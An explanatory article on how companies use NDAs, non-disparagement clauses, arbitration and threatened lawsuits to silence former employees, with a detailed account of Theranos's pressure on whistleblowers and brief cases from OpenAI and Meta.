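# Non-disparagement agreements and legal intimidation of former employees, from Theranos to OpenAI

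## What can a company use to keep a former employee silent?

Companies have several legal means of keeping former employees quiet about what they saw at work. Some are contracts that people sign when they join or leave. Others put pressure on people afterwards, through financial threats, private hearings or lawsuits. Employers use most of these means for ordinary reasons, but they can also use them to hide fraud or suppress warnings.

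Theranos, a private blood-testing company in California, raised more than $700 million on the claim that its portable analyser could run comprehensive tests on drops of blood from a finger. The device could complete only a few tests, according to the US securities regulator, the SEC, in *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018). Confidentiality agreements and threats of litigation helped the company hide this. Until May 2024, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, told departing staff to promise never to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. It abandoned the practice within a week of the first press report, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

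### Secrets and criticism

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids someone from revealing information defined as confidential. According to Acas' *Using non-disclosure agreements*, official guidance for British workplaces, an NDA can be part of an employment contract, part of a settlement or a separate document, and an employer can sue a worker who breaks it. How much a worker must keep secret depends on how confidential information is defined. Judge Silverman noted in *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company* (2011) that an internal Boeing policy presumed all the company's non-public information to be "proprietary, confidential, and/or trade secret", which is broad enough to cover even the number of people on a team.

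A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise a company, and a person can break it without revealing anything. Suppose a former employee of an AI company tells an interviewer that "the safety team was understaffed". If she is drawing on internal headcount figures, she may have breached her NDA. If the company listed the whole team on its website, she has only given an opinion on public facts, but she has probably still breached a non-disparagement clause, because the remark makes the company look careless. An employee can also break an NDA without criticising the company, for example by telling a friend that its unreleased product is superb.

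Truth is no defence to a claim that a former employee breached a non-disparagement clause. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, but a non-disparagement clause is a contract and covers whatever the parties agreed to. Natalie Groot, a lawyer who represents employers, says on *Practical Policies* (2025), a podcast from the law firm Mintz, that true statements can breach such clauses and that her firm drafts them to cover opinions as well as facts. Her example is "In my opinion, so-and-so is a bad manager", which is disparaging but not defamatory.

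American courts have enforced such clauses against true statements. In *Eichelkraut v. Camp*, Judge Smith (1999) of Georgia's Court of Appeals considered the case of two former employees who had settled a dispute with Wayne Camp, an accountant. Both sides had promised to make no "disparaging or defamatory remarks". One of the two then sent anonymous letters to a federal judge, a professional society and a journalist, reporting that Camp was under criminal investigation. The pair argued that the letters were true and so could not be disparaging. The court disagreed, based on the text of the agreement. It reasoned that "disparaging or defamatory" had to mean more than "defamatory" alone. The clause also barred Camp's side from saying that the two had lost their jobs involuntarily, which nobody seemed to dispute, so the parties had evidently meant to ban some true statements. Because the ruling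 depended on the wording, a narrower clause might have led to a different result, but National Law Review's *Negotiating and Enforcing Anti-Disparagement Clauses* reports that many courts have taken the same view of truthful statements.

Non-disparagement clauses often have no end date, according to the entry *nondisparagement clause* in the glossary of the publisher IRMI. A lifelong promise not to criticise does not weaken the way an NDA may once the information it covers is public or out of date.

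### What the employee gets in return

A non-disparagement clause is usually part of a longer exit document that also includes a general release. In the release, the departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer, typically every claim that has arisen up to the day of signing. Employers want the release because someone who signs it can no longer sue over, for example, a discriminatory dismissal.

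A contract of this kind generally needs consideration, meaning what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. The EEOC, the US agency that enforces federal discrimination law, explains in *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements* that an employer seeking a waiver of discrimination claims must offer something of value to which the worker is not already entitled. Severance pay on top of everything owed counts, but holiday pay the worker has already earned does not. In one case the agency describes, a court upheld a release for which a laid-off car worker had received $100,000; she had a college degree, a lawyer and ample time to think. In another, a court refused to enforce a release against a man with a high-school education because it never mentioned discrimination claims and he could reasonably have misread it.

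Financial need alone does not invalidate a signed release. The EEOC cites the case of a woman who signed one in exchange for ten weeks' pay. She later called the offer an ultimatum because she was her family's only earner and her grandchildren's guardian, but the court held that this was not duress.

Vested equity is a share in a company that an employee has already earned by working there for the required time. Losing it leaves a person poorer, perhaps by most of several years' pay, whereas turning down severance leaves them no worse off than before the offer. A Vox report that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog described the equity at stake for a departing OpenAI employee as "likely worth millions of dollars". Letting people keep what they own gives them nothing new, so on the EEOC's reasoning it looks like poor consideration for any promise. To use vested equity as leverage,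 a company needs a right in its earlier equity documents to take it back, known as a clawback. Shares in a private company also have no open market, and holders can often sell only at a tender event, a sale that the company arranges. If the company can exclude a former employee from these events, it can make their equity close to worthless without taking any of it.

### Enforcement, and the threat of it

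Many agreements make their own existence confidential. According to Acas, an agreement can cover the sum paid, the other terms, the circumstances that led to the deal and sometimes the fact that there is a deal at all, and it may list people whom the worker can tell. By the account that Willison quotes, a former OpenAI employee broke the company's exit agreement merely by acknowledging that it existed. This secrecy also affects outsiders, because a journalist who hears nothing bad about a company from its former staff cannot tell whether they have no complaints or have agreed not to voice them.

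An arbitration clause can keep a dispute out of public court, because both sides agree in advance that a private decision-maker will settle it instead of a judge. This can give a company a lot of power, as the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams shows. She was director of global public policy at Facebook, now Meta, until the company fired her in 2017, and her severance agreement included both an arbitration clause and a non-disparagement clause. The Washington Times (2025) reported that when her memoir *Careless People* appeared in March 2025, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it and to make no disparaging remarks about Meta, whether or not she believed them true. The arbitrator ruled in her absence, and her later complaint says Meta had sent its notice to an email address she had not used in years, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces federal suit over $50,000 per speech gag on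 its own whistleblower*.

She sued in June 2026 to have the order lifted and the severance agreement set aside, arguing that she had signed under duress. *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Meta's response that the book is full of false claims and that an arbitrator has already found it in breach of an agreement she was well paid to sign. Meta puts the payout at $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. The emergency order found only that Meta was likely to win, not that the book had breached the agreement.

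Meta is also claiming $50,000 for each breach. Damages fixed in advance like this are called liquidated damages, and they help employers, who otherwise struggle to show how much a critical remark has cost them. Lawyers at Mintz knew of only two recent awards in Massachusetts for breach of a non-disparagement clause, one of about $10,000 and one closer to $100,000. Courts scrutinize pre-set sums and may refuse to enforce one that works as a penalty. They are also reluctant to ban speech in advance. By comparison, the order against Wynn-Williams and the sum Meta wants from her are both unusually severe.

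A fee-shifting clause raises the stakes of a lawsuit by making the loser pay the winner's legal fees. In American lawsuits, each side normally pays its own. National Law Review warns companies that if they sue and fail to prove their losses, they may owe the former employee's fees. But a large company can absorb that bill and most individuals cannot, so the clause is more frightening for the former employee.

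A company can sue a former employee over trade secrets even if the employee never signed an agreement. A trade secret is information that has value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Statutes let the owner sue anyone who takes or discloses it improperly. The claim covers information and files, not criticism itself, but critics are still exposed to it because the documents that would prove their point usually belong to the company. Acas illustrates the legitimate limit with an example from contract law, in which a worker has signed an NDA covering the employer's emissions data. The employer cannot stop the worker from blowing the whistle about the data, but it can sue if the worker sells the data to a competitor.

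The cheapest tool is a letter in which the company's lawyers cite the clause, allege a breach and demand silence or a retraction by a certain date. No judge has looked at the claim, and the letter has no legal force beyond that of the contract it cites, but the former employee learns from it that a lawsuit may follow and what it might cost. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, quotes an essay in which Wynn-Williams wrote, "You worry which word will produce the next legal letter."

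### From the first day to the first interview

People sign NDAs when they are hired, often along with the job offer. A candidate with other offers has some bargaining power then, but little reason to use it to negotiate a confidentiality clause, because they have nothing to disclose yet. The promise can matter years later. When a group of OpenAI whistleblowers went public in June 2024 with few specific allegations, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed to agreements they had signed as a condition of working there.

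Companies have less need to ban criticism by current employees, who already owe a duty of loyalty and can be fired. They focus on non-disparagement when an employee leaves. By then the employee knows what they could say about the company, but they are losing their salary and the employer has written the agreement. Senior executives commonly negotiate their severance terms when they are hired, according to the EEOC, while other employees first see a waiver when they leave. US law gives a little protection to workers aged 40 and over, who get at least 21 days to consider a waiver of age-discrimination claims and seven more to revoke it.

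Companies turn to letters, arbitration and lawsuits last, once someone has spoken or seems about to. By then the two sides have little left to bargain over except how much the dispute will cost, and the side with more money can afford to wait. Camp, the accountant in Georgia, still owed his former employees two instalments of $20,721.88 under their settlement when he sued them. The court let him pay the money into its registry, so they could not collect it while the case went on.

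### The case for such agreements

These tools have legitimate uses. A company that could not bind its engineers to secrecy would struggle to share designs or customer records with them. The law firm Foley & Lardner argues in *Two Can Keep a Secret… If the Contract Holds Up* that confidential settlements can suit both parties, because the employer can dispose of a meritless claim without publicity and the employee knows that the complaint will not follow them to the next job. A non-disparagement agreement can also be fair if the employer pays money it did not already owe and the employee has time to consider the terms and get advice. According to *What are NDAs?*, by the British legal-information site Legal Choices, NDAs become a problem when their wording is too wide or leaves people feeling unable to report unlawful conduct.

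Mutual promises seldom bind both sides equally, though they look like the fairest option. Groot tells her clients never to agree that "the company" will not disparage someone, because an intern's remark in a bar could then put it in breach. That worry is reasonable, but the promise she prefers only requires the company to give a few named managers a written instruction. If a manager ignores it and disparages the employee, the company has still kept its promise, while the employee would break theirs by disparaging the company.

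Whether a clause is proper can depend on its effect rather than its name. Foley & Lardner describes a New Jersey case in which a woman who had settled a claim said on television that the defendants had abused her for eight years. The defendants invoked her non-disparagement clause. State law restricted agreements that conceal the details of harassment and discrimination claims, and the state's Supreme Court held unanimously that this law covered any clause with that effect, whatever it was called.

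### Telling an agency and telling a newspaper

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing that the law shields from retaliation, and it usually has to be made to a particular kind of recipient. In the US, a severance agreement cannot stop a worker from filing a charge with the EEOC or helping its investigations, and an employer cannot require her to return her severance pay before she files. In Britain, Acas advises that an NDA cannot stop someone from whistleblowing or reporting a crime to the police. Well-drafted contracts state these exceptions in a carve-out, a passage that exempts something from a ban.

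Statements to the press have much weaker protection. Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann were auditors at Boeing who thought that managers were pressing them to approve weak financial controls. They complained internally, then gave information and company emails to a Seattle newspaper, and Boeing fired them. They sued under a federal law that protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud. Judge Silverman and two colleagues held that the law covered only reports to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors. The auditors had argued that a news story may cause information to reach Congress. The court answered that this reading would protect a disclosure to almost anyone. The judges added that Congress knew how to write a broader rule, because another statute protects federal government employees for "any disclosure" of certain kinds of wrongdoing.

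So the law could have protected the auditors' complaints to their own managers, but it did not protect the same complaints in a newspaper. Wynn-Williams was in a similar position in the spring of 2025, when she testified about Meta before a Senate subcommittee four weeks after the arbitrator forbade her to promote her book.

However, a letter to an official recipient can still breach a non-disparagement agreement. In the Georgia case, the court counted one letter to a federal judge and another to a professional body as breaches. The writers claimed privilege, which protects certain communications from defamation suits, but the court said privilege was irrelevant to a claim for breach of contract.

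Whether the remark about the understaffed safety team is protected depends on who hears it. It could well be a protected disclosure if it is part of a report to the SEC that the company misled investors about its safety work. Making the same remark in a newspaper interview may breach the contract. If the company has misled nobody and broken no law, and the team is merely too small for the job, there may be no agency responsible for receiving the report.

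## How did Theranos enforce secrecy before 2015?

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and ran it until 2018. Her romantic partner, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, became its president in 2009. They told investors that the Theranos analyser could run any blood test, and more accurately than an ordinary laboratory. Employees could see that this was false. The company never used its device for more than 12 types of test and ran most patient samples on other manufacturers' machines, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), which cites testimony from Holmes's fraud trial. When Theranos began testing customers of the Walgreens pharmacy chain in September 2013, it had not validated any test for patients on any version of the device. Throughout 2014 it promised Walgreens that fewer than 10% of patients would need a needle in the vein instead of a finger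 prick, but the true share never fell below 40%.

The public learned of this only in October 2015, when the Wall Street Journal published an investigation. By then, scientists had been resigning over the device for at least two years.

### Agreements and locked doors

In April 2012 Holmes emailed a colleague, David Doyle, to ask him to write a short document for team leaders about the company's trade secrets. Doyle and Holmes's *trade secret policy* (2012), a trial exhibit, contains her email, which called for "extra confidentiality procedures (even inside a given team)" to cover methods that Theranos did not plan to patent. Three weeks later Doyle sent her a draft, *Trade secret policy reminder* (2012), which describes the secrecy system in detail. The exhibit containing the draft does not show whether Holmes ever passed it on to the team leaders.

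Under the draft, every employee and consultant had to sign a confidentiality agreement, and people on sensitive tasks had to sign another for the project. Visitors had to sign one for themselves, and another for any organisation they represented, before entering the building. Key cards would open only some doors, and company policy prohibited unauthorised recordings. Doyle asked team leaders to help monitor these measures and to tell management promptly about any security lapse or suspected misconduct, so that Theranos could assert its legal rights. When people left, the company was to remind them that their obligations continued and ask them to return or destroy any confidential information they still had.

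The draft mentions no ban on criticism. *Legal Threats*, a personal blog post about *Bad Blood*, the book on Theranos by the Journal reporter John Carreyrou, claims that the company's NDAs contained non-disparagement clauses. But the post draws on the audiobook and quotes no contract, so it is weak evidence. Theranos may not have needed such a clause, because the most damaging thing a former employee could say was that the device failed its checks, and anyone who knew that had learned it at work, under an NDA.

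Doyle made the problem worse by telling team leaders that "negative information", such as the fact that a particular method does not work, can be a trade secret. That is a fair statement of the law, and it makes sense in an honest laboratory, because a competitor who learns which approaches failed can avoid trying them. At Theranos, however, the most valuable negative information was that the product did not work. A lab worker who took the policy literally could conclude that telling an outsider about failed quality checks was a kind of theft. A court might well have disagreed where patients' health was at stake, but the worker would have needed a lawyer to know that.

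Most of Doyle's list would suit any biotechnology company. A company that never asked its staff to sign anything could lose its trade secret rights. Theranos also had reason to be careful, since six months earlier it had accused a former partner at its own law firm of leaking its patent applications. Holmes's request for secrecy within a team is harder to justify on these grounds, because teammates usually need to know one another's findings.

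### What employees could tell each other

Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story* describes how these rules affected Tyler Shultz, a young research engineer who later became one of the Journal's sources. He said the company encouraged research teams not to exchange information and gave researchers a list of basic scientific words to avoid when describing a project. Employees could not name Theranos as their employer and could say only that they worked for a biotech company. Shultz did not tell his girlfriend where he had been working until he was free of the secrecy agreement.

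These rules made the fraud harder to recognise as well as to report. Shultz and Erika Cheung, a lab associate who also later spoke out, were both in their first jobs after university. A new graduate who sees a machine fail repeatedly may wonder whether all new machines do. It would be natural to ask a former professor or a friend at another laboratory, but difficult to do so without naming the employer or describing the work.

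It was also hard for employees to learn much by asking colleagues. *The Theranos Whistleblower*, a teaching case by Skeet, Lee and Cabral based on an interview with Shultz, reports that he sent the statistics team data he knew fell short of the requirements for validating a test, and that it came back as validated. For the same tests, the laboratory was using different numbers from those in the validation reports. Shultz had seen both sets, which was unusual, but someone who saw only one could assume that another team had better numbers.

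Skeet and colleagues report that Theranos also kept visiting inspectors out of the room where its machines were. The U.S. Attorney's Office similarly writes that Holmes deceived regulators in 2013 by sending them along a route that included only third-party machines. In August of that year, she also showed Walgreens executives a Theranos device and let them believe it was testing their blood, when a third-party machine was testing it. An employee who knew about these visits could not expect an inspector or a business partner to discover the problem without an insider's help.

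### Raising concerns inside the company

Avie Tevanian, a Theranos director who had led the team that built Apple's Mac OS X, was one of the first people to lose his position after asking questions. By his account, reported by Dunn, Thompson and colleagues (2019) in *Ex-Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes says 'I don't know' 600-plus times*, he raised many concerns about the product, Holmes began to ignore him, and she eventually had another director ask him to resign, which he did. Unlike a lab worker with the same doubts, Tevanian had money, a reputation of his own, and a role that included overseeing Holmes.

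The evidence about ordinary employees is more mixed. Shultz told an audience at Boston College that he had heard secondhand of colleagues who lost their jobs immediately after questioning test results. Cheung gave a first-hand account of milder pressure, telling Dunn and colleagues that a supervisor instructed her not to speak up when quality controls kept failing and Theranos went on processing patient samples.

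The best written evidence is an email from Balwani, who replied in Holmes's place after Shultz sent her a list of his concerns. Balwani called one of Shultz's comments reckless and demanded an apology. If anyone else had made these statements, he wrote, "we would have held them accountable in the strongest way". He was making an exception because Shultz's grandfather was George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who sat on the Theranos board. Employees without a relative on the board could expect the punishment that Balwani said he was withholding.

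Many of those who objected left. Several scientists resigned before the Walgreens launch because they did not want unreliable devices used on real patients, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office. Holmes responded to their concerns by saying that she had made a promise to the customer and had little choice but to go ahead. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director, resigned in November 2014 because he felt pressured to vouch for results he did not trust. He took steps to preserve evidence and thought about how to reveal what was happening. He also considered filing a whistleblower lawsuit, according to Dark Daily's report of his testimony to the jury. Although he was a physician with legal responsibility for the laboratory's results, he saw no obvious safe way to make the problem public.

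### Suing former employees

Theranos showed early on that it would sue its own employees. According to a Conventus Law timeline (2019), it sued three of them in 2007 for infringing its intellectual property. That date needs some caution because the timeline is careless elsewhere. It gives the amount Theranos raised in 2004 as about $6 billion, while Skeet and colleagues put it at $6 million. The timeline also doesn't show whether the three had taken anything, and Theranos was entitled to sue if they had.

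In his Boston College talk, Shultz recalled that Theranos had sued a group of former employees and then told the whole company by email, "so that we knew that we could get sued". He gave no date. He joined several years after 2007, so he may have meant a later suit, or he may have been repeating a story from colleagues who had been there longer.

In either case, the email would have affected far more people than the suit, because few employees read court filings and most would read an email from management about former colleagues being sued. The accusation of taking company information was also frightening for anyone who had kept documents to prove that tests were failing.

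### Theranos against the Fuisz family

The company's biggest lawsuit of this period was against outsiders. On 26 October 2011, Theranos and Holmes sued Richard Fuisz, his sons Joseph and John, and the family's company, Fuisz Pharma. Richard and Joseph held a patent on a way for doctors or drug companies to program a blood analyser with a threshold suited to a patient's treatment. John had been a partner at McDermott Will & Emery, a law firm that had once represented Theranos. Theranos alleged that he had used his position to read four of its unpublished patent applications and passed the contents to his father and brother. The family denied it.

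Theranos hired Boies Schiller, whose founder, David Boies, was one of the best-known trial lawyers in the United States. He had led the government's antitrust case against Microsoft and represented Al Gore before the Supreme Court, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *Bad Blood*. The same guide says Fuisz was not worried when he received the lawsuit, because he believed he had worked out what devices like Theranos's would need and filed for a patent first. For the related patent case alone, Patexia's *Fuisz Pharma LLC v. Theranos Inc* lists at least four Boies Schiller lawyers on Theranos's side and two from another firm.

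In June 2012, Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed John from Theranos's lawsuit, along with part of the case against the other defendants (*Order Granting Defendant John R. Fuisz's Motion to Dismiss*). Winnick (2012) reported in *Ex-McDermott Atty Gets Theranos Trade Secrets Suit Trimmed* that Theranos had brought most of its claims too late. The remaining claims kept Richard and Joseph in court for almost 21 more months.

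The family had responded six days after Theranos sued, when Fuisz Pharma filed its own suit in Delaware claiming that Theranos was infringing the patent. Fuisz Pharma had to explain how Theranos's products used the patented method, but it did not know how the products worked. Its lawyers argued that the products must infringe because Theranos itself had called the patent a copy of its inventions. They complained that public information about the products was "extremely limited" and offered to add detail once they had seen Theranos's documents. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Strike Infringement Contentions* (2012) rejected this approach and paused the exchange of evidence on infringement. The ruling applied an ordinary rule that stops people from suing first and looking for evidence later. But it also meant that Theranos's secrecy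 protected it in court, because Fuisz Pharma needed details from the documents before it could get access to them.

In September 2013 Judge Paul Grewal considered the family's request to end Theranos's main claims without a trial. He wrote in *Theranos, Inc. et al v. Fuisz Technologies, Ltd. et al* (2013) that direct evidence of theft was "essentially non-existent". No witness or document showed that John had passed anything on. Grewal sent the case to trial anyway, because the law allows a jury to rely on circumstantial evidence. John had been able to open the files without detection, and two experts for Theranos thought it unlikely that his father and brother had come up with the ideas independently. The judge stressed that the family also had support for its side.

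Employees had more cause than the Fuiszes to worry about this reasoning. Grewal noted that access and similarity can also be evidence in trade secret cases, and everyone in the Theranos laboratory had access to something secret. If a newspaper printed details that matched an internal report, the company could make a similar argument against anyone with access to the report, even if it could not prove who had talked. The analogy is imperfect because Theranos also had to persuade the judge that the similarity was close, but an employee would have had to pay lawyers to make that point.

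The two sides settled on 17 March 2014, the third day of the trial. They agreed that all the claims in the Fuisz patent were invalid, and the court dismissed Theranos's complaint for good, according to Bloomberg Law's *Theranos, Fuisz Settle IP Theft Litigation; Bodily Fluid Analyzer Patent Found Invalid* (2014). The settlement removed a patent that could have caused Theranos trouble, but no jury decided whether John had leaked the applications.

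The case had lasted 874 days, according to RPX's docket summary, *Theranos, Inc. et al v. Fuisz Technologies, Ltd. et al*. During that time the family had defended one suit, pursued another, gone through extensive exchanges of evidence and given up the confidentiality of its communications with its lawyers to show that it had nothing to hide. Theranos had dropped its claim for damages in May 2013, but the family kept paying to defend the case for another ten months. A salaried lab worker would have had far less money for lawyers and nothing to win comparable to the company and patent Richard Fuisz was fighting for.

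### Ian Gibbons

The Fuisz case also affected Ian Gibbons, who had not chosen to take part in it. Gibbons was a biochemist with degrees from Cambridge and more than 60 US patents, and Theranos had hired him in 2005 as its chief scientist, according to CBS News' *Widow of Theranos scientist blames Elizabeth Holmes for her husband's death*. Theranos claimed that Holmes and another employee were the true inventors of what the Fuisz patent covered. Gibbons was well placed to know what the company had invented and when, so the Fuiszes' lawyers had an obvious reason to question him.

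On 15 May 2013 Gibbons learned that he had to give a deposition two days later, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. In a deposition, the other side's lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. An NDA generally does not excuse the witness from answering, though a court can keep the answers confidential. Gibbons died by suicide later that month.

Most of what is known about Gibbons's view of the deposition comes from his widow, Rochelle. The blog post *But What About Ian Gibbons* (2022) quotes a news report of her account. Her husband had told her that there was no invention at Theranos and that he could not imagine why people gave it money. After he shared his worries with a friend who had ties to the company, Theranos fired him, then rehired him in a lower position. She said he feared losing his job if he told the truth about the technology under oath. She blames Holmes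 for his death.

Her account is plausible, and she was the person closest to him, but it is still her interpretation of why he died. The deposition and his death came close together, which does not prove that one caused the other. Her account also contains no evidence that Theranos ordered him to lie. Under the circumstances she describes, the company would not have needed to, because he had already lost his position once after talking to the wrong person, and the company's opponents were about to question him about its technology.

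Colleagues who knew about the deposition could have seen that even an employee who never contacted a reporter or a regulator might have to choose between lying under oath and contradicting their employer.

According to the same post, Theranos responded to the news of his death by asking for any company property he still had. Doyle's draft policy had called for asking this of anyone who stopped working with the company, so the request may have been routine, though it was cruel to send it to a new widow.

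A decade later, in her appeal against her fraud conviction, Holmes claimed that Gibbons had told her in 2010 that the newest version of the device could run any test. The U.S. Attorney's Office replied that his presentations from the time had described what the device would be able to do in the future.

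## What did Theranos do when former employees spoke out?

Three former employees of the Theranos laboratory became sources for John Carreyrou's articles in the Wall Street Journal: Tyler Shultz, Erika Cheung and the laboratory director, Adam Rosendorff. All three had first raised their concerns inside the company and had left by the end of 2014. When Holmes and Balwani learned in 2015 that Carreyrou was asking questions, Theranos sent lawyers and private investigators after people it suspected of helping him, and threatened several of them with lawsuits. It never sued Shultz, Cheung, Carreyrou or the Journal.

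Much of the three's criticism concerned how Theranos treated inconsistent results. Its device tested six small portions of a patient's sample, and software discarded any outliers and averaged the rest, according to *Order Re* (2021), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on what evidence the jury at Holmes's trial could hear. Suppose six readings of one sample are 80, 98, 100, 101, 103 and 130. Without the first and last, the other four agree to within five points, and a doctor who sees only their average cannot know that two of the six readings were far off. Prosecutors expected Rosendorff to testify that this was "not good laboratory practice". Shultz also saw Theranos discard outliers from its validation reports, as KQED reports, and Cheung saw it do the same when quality checks failed.

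### Tyler Shultz

Shultz decided to act after his team tested their own blood for syphilis and more than 20% of them got a false positive. Theranos validated the test anyway, according to *Inside a Whistleblower's Ordeal* (Smith, 2025), a report of a talk Shultz gave in Dallas. He asked Holmes about the accuracy figures on the company's website, and she sent him to the vice president in charge of biostatistics, whose answers did not satisfy him. On 11 April 2014 he emailed Holmes to complain that Theranos had doctored research and ignored failed quality checks. Holmes forwarded the email to Balwani, who sent a furious reply about holding people accountable, and Shultz resigned the same day, according to a Journal account quoted in Techdirt's *Theranos's Insane Campaign To Punish Whistleblower*.

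He also complained to New York State's laboratory regulator under an alias, which kept his name out of anything the state might show the company. Theranos was still testing patients a year and a half after the complaint.

Tyler Shultz and Cheung also took their concerns to Tyler's grandfather, George Shultz, who was on the board. Over dinner at his home, they described problems with the hardware, software and quality control. Cheung recalled telling him, "What they're telling you is not actually what's going on internally", according to Bloomberg News' *Elizabeth Holmes' lawyer pokes at whistle-blower, delicately* (2021). George Shultz was not persuaded. He told his grandson that Theranos devices were flying on medical helicopters in Afghanistan and that surgeons in San Francisco were using them in operating rooms. Prosecutors later alleged that Holmes had knowingly made a similar false claim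 to investors about battlefield use. Tyler kept trying to persuade his grandfather, who had recruited several of the other directors. In an interview with Michigan Public (2022), he recalled telling him that he could still get his friends out and lead the board in holding Holmes to account.

In 2015 Shultz began talking to Carreyrou on a prepaid phone bought with cash, but Theranos suspected him within weeks. When he told his father, his father was angrier than Shultz had ever seen him and asked whether he knew "how much they love to sue people". Theranos had already kept the Fuisz family in court for more than two years.

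Theranos's lawyers confronted Tyler Shultz at the home of his grandfather, George Shultz. They had told George that they wanted his grandson to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they were waiting in the house, out of Tyler's sight. By Smith's account, they then demanded that Tyler sign papers taking back what he had said or face devastating lawsuits. The argument became so heated that George asked them to leave. Holmes testified that George was angry about the incident and told her so, according to Bloomberg's *Holmes Says She Edited Misleading Walgreens Report*. Bloomberg places Boies himself in the house, but Tyler's account mentions only lawyers for Theranos, so Bloomberg may mean Boies's firm.

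One of the papers was an affidavit, a written statement under oath. According to KRWG's *Elizabeth Holmes grilled by prosecutors on witness stand*, Shultz was to swear that he had never spoken to the Journal and to name every employee he knew who had. Bloomberg instead reports that the aim was to get him to admit he was a source. Both may be right if the lawyers asked for a confession first and a denial later.

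Theranos could reasonably have asked Shultz to return documents and stop disclosing real secrets. The affidavit that KRWG describes would not have protected any secrets. Shultz would have lied under oath by signing it, because he had spoken to the Journal. Theranos could then have told the paper's editors that a source had disowned the story, and it would have had a list of other people to threaten.

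Someone told Shultz that signing would "end a world of suffering", but he refused. Theranos accused him of leaking trade secrets and violating his NDA, and private investigators followed him. By November 2016 he and his parents had spent more than $400,000 on legal fees, he told the Journal, although Theranos never filed a complaint in court. Smith more recently put the figure at nearly half a million. His parents said they would sell their house to pay for his defence but begged him not to make them do it. Shultz had applied to the SEC for a whistleblower reward, and a decade later he did not know whether he would ever get one.

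### Erika Cheung

Cheung told the medical news site STAT, in an interview republished in KQED's *Theranos Whistleblower Erika Cheung Thinks Elizabeth Holmes Should Spend Years in Prison*, that she had to sign an NDA before Theranos would interview her for a job. When she asked about the technology in the job interview, Holmes said the answers were trade secrets until she joined. After joining, Cheung sometimes stayed in the laboratory until three in the morning trying to get quality checks to pass. She quit after about seven months.

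In 2015 a man waited all day in a car outside Erika Cheung's new workplace to hand her a letter from David Boies, Theranos's lawyer. In the letter, Boies accused her of stealing trade secrets and defaming Theranos, and threatened to sue. Prison Professors, a website for people facing prison, reports that the letter was addressed to a temporary home she had only just moved into. That site is a weak source, but the detail fits stronger evidence. Fox Business' *The Elizabeth Holmes trial* reports that prosecutors at Holmes's trial produced invoices showing Theranos had paid two private investigators $150,000 to follow Cheung and Shultz.

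Theranos had a stranger deliver the letter to Cheung by hand, after a day's wait, instead of mailing it. The delivery also showed her that the company knew where to find her and was willing to spend money to do so. She told jurors that she expected a lawsuit for talking to Carreyrou.

Holmes testified that Theranos had not tried to threaten Cheung, though she acknowledged that Boies had threatened Cheung with a lawsuit. She said she had known that the company's lawyers were "following up" to keep Cheung from disclosing trade secrets. She also said emphatically that she wished Theranos had treated Cheung differently and listened to her (Carpenter, 2021, *Elizabeth Holmes concedes mistakes—to a point*).

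The letter may have hurt Theranos more than it helped. *Tearful Theranos Whistleblower Says Boies Threatened Suit* (Atkins, 2022) reports that Cheung testified at Balwani's trial that she wrote to federal regulators about the blood tests after receiving Boies's letter. MassDevice reports that she alerted regulators around the time she resigned. Atkins's version comes from Cheung's own testimony about the timing, and it also fits the September 2015 arrival of inspectors from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories.

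The letter left Cheung little to gain by keeping quiet, since Boies had already accused her of theft and defamation. The law also protects a report to a regulator much better than an interview with a newspaper. Still, the order of events does not prove that the letter drove her to write.

### Adam Rosendorff

Theranos should have taken Rosendorff's warnings most seriously, because as laboratory director he was responsible for the results. He took his concerns to Holmes shortly before Theranos began testing Walgreens customers. He testified that she trembled, her voice broke, and she told him the laboratory could fall back on conventional machines when it needed to. ABC 17 News' *Former lab director who helped reporter break Theranos story* adds that colleagues sent some emails about worrying test results to Holmes and Balwani but not to him. After Theranos began using its own device for patients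 that November, he emailed Balwani that the laboratory was not complying with CLIA, the federal law on clinical laboratories.

Some of the emails help Holmes. In one, she told Rosendorff not to do anything "you're not completely confident in", according to Courthouse News. It also reported that none of the employees who had testified by then said she had personally pressured them to lie.

Rosendorff had sent copies of work emails to a private account. According to Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood*, where Rosendorff appears under a false name, Theranos found out and its lawyers pressed him to delete them. He did so after consulting his own lawyer. Theranos arguably had the right to insist, since the emails were its property and he had signed a confidentiality agreement. But they were also the best evidence that he had warned his superiors, as laboratory director, about results that patients were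 relying on. He still talked to Carreyrou because he wanted to "alert the public", but without the emails he needed other people to back up his account.

### Doctors, a widow and the Journal

Theranos also pressured people who had never worked for it. According to *Bad Blood*, company representatives visited doctors in Arizona who had told Carreyrou about suspicious results. Some of the doctors signed retractions that Theranos had prepared, and others refused. After Ian Gibbons's widow, Rochelle, talked to a reporter, Boies's firm wrote to her attorney that Theranos had no wish to sue her but would have no other option "unless she immediately ceases these actions".

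Holmes and Balwani texted each other about intervening when Carreyrou had his blood tested at a Theranos centre for his story, and they tried to guess his sources, according to Talking Biz News. Balwani texted that Carreyrou seemed to be "looking to write something negative". A prosecutor asked Holmes whether she had hired Fusion GPS, an opposition research firm, to look into Carreyrou. She answered that she could not tell from the texts.

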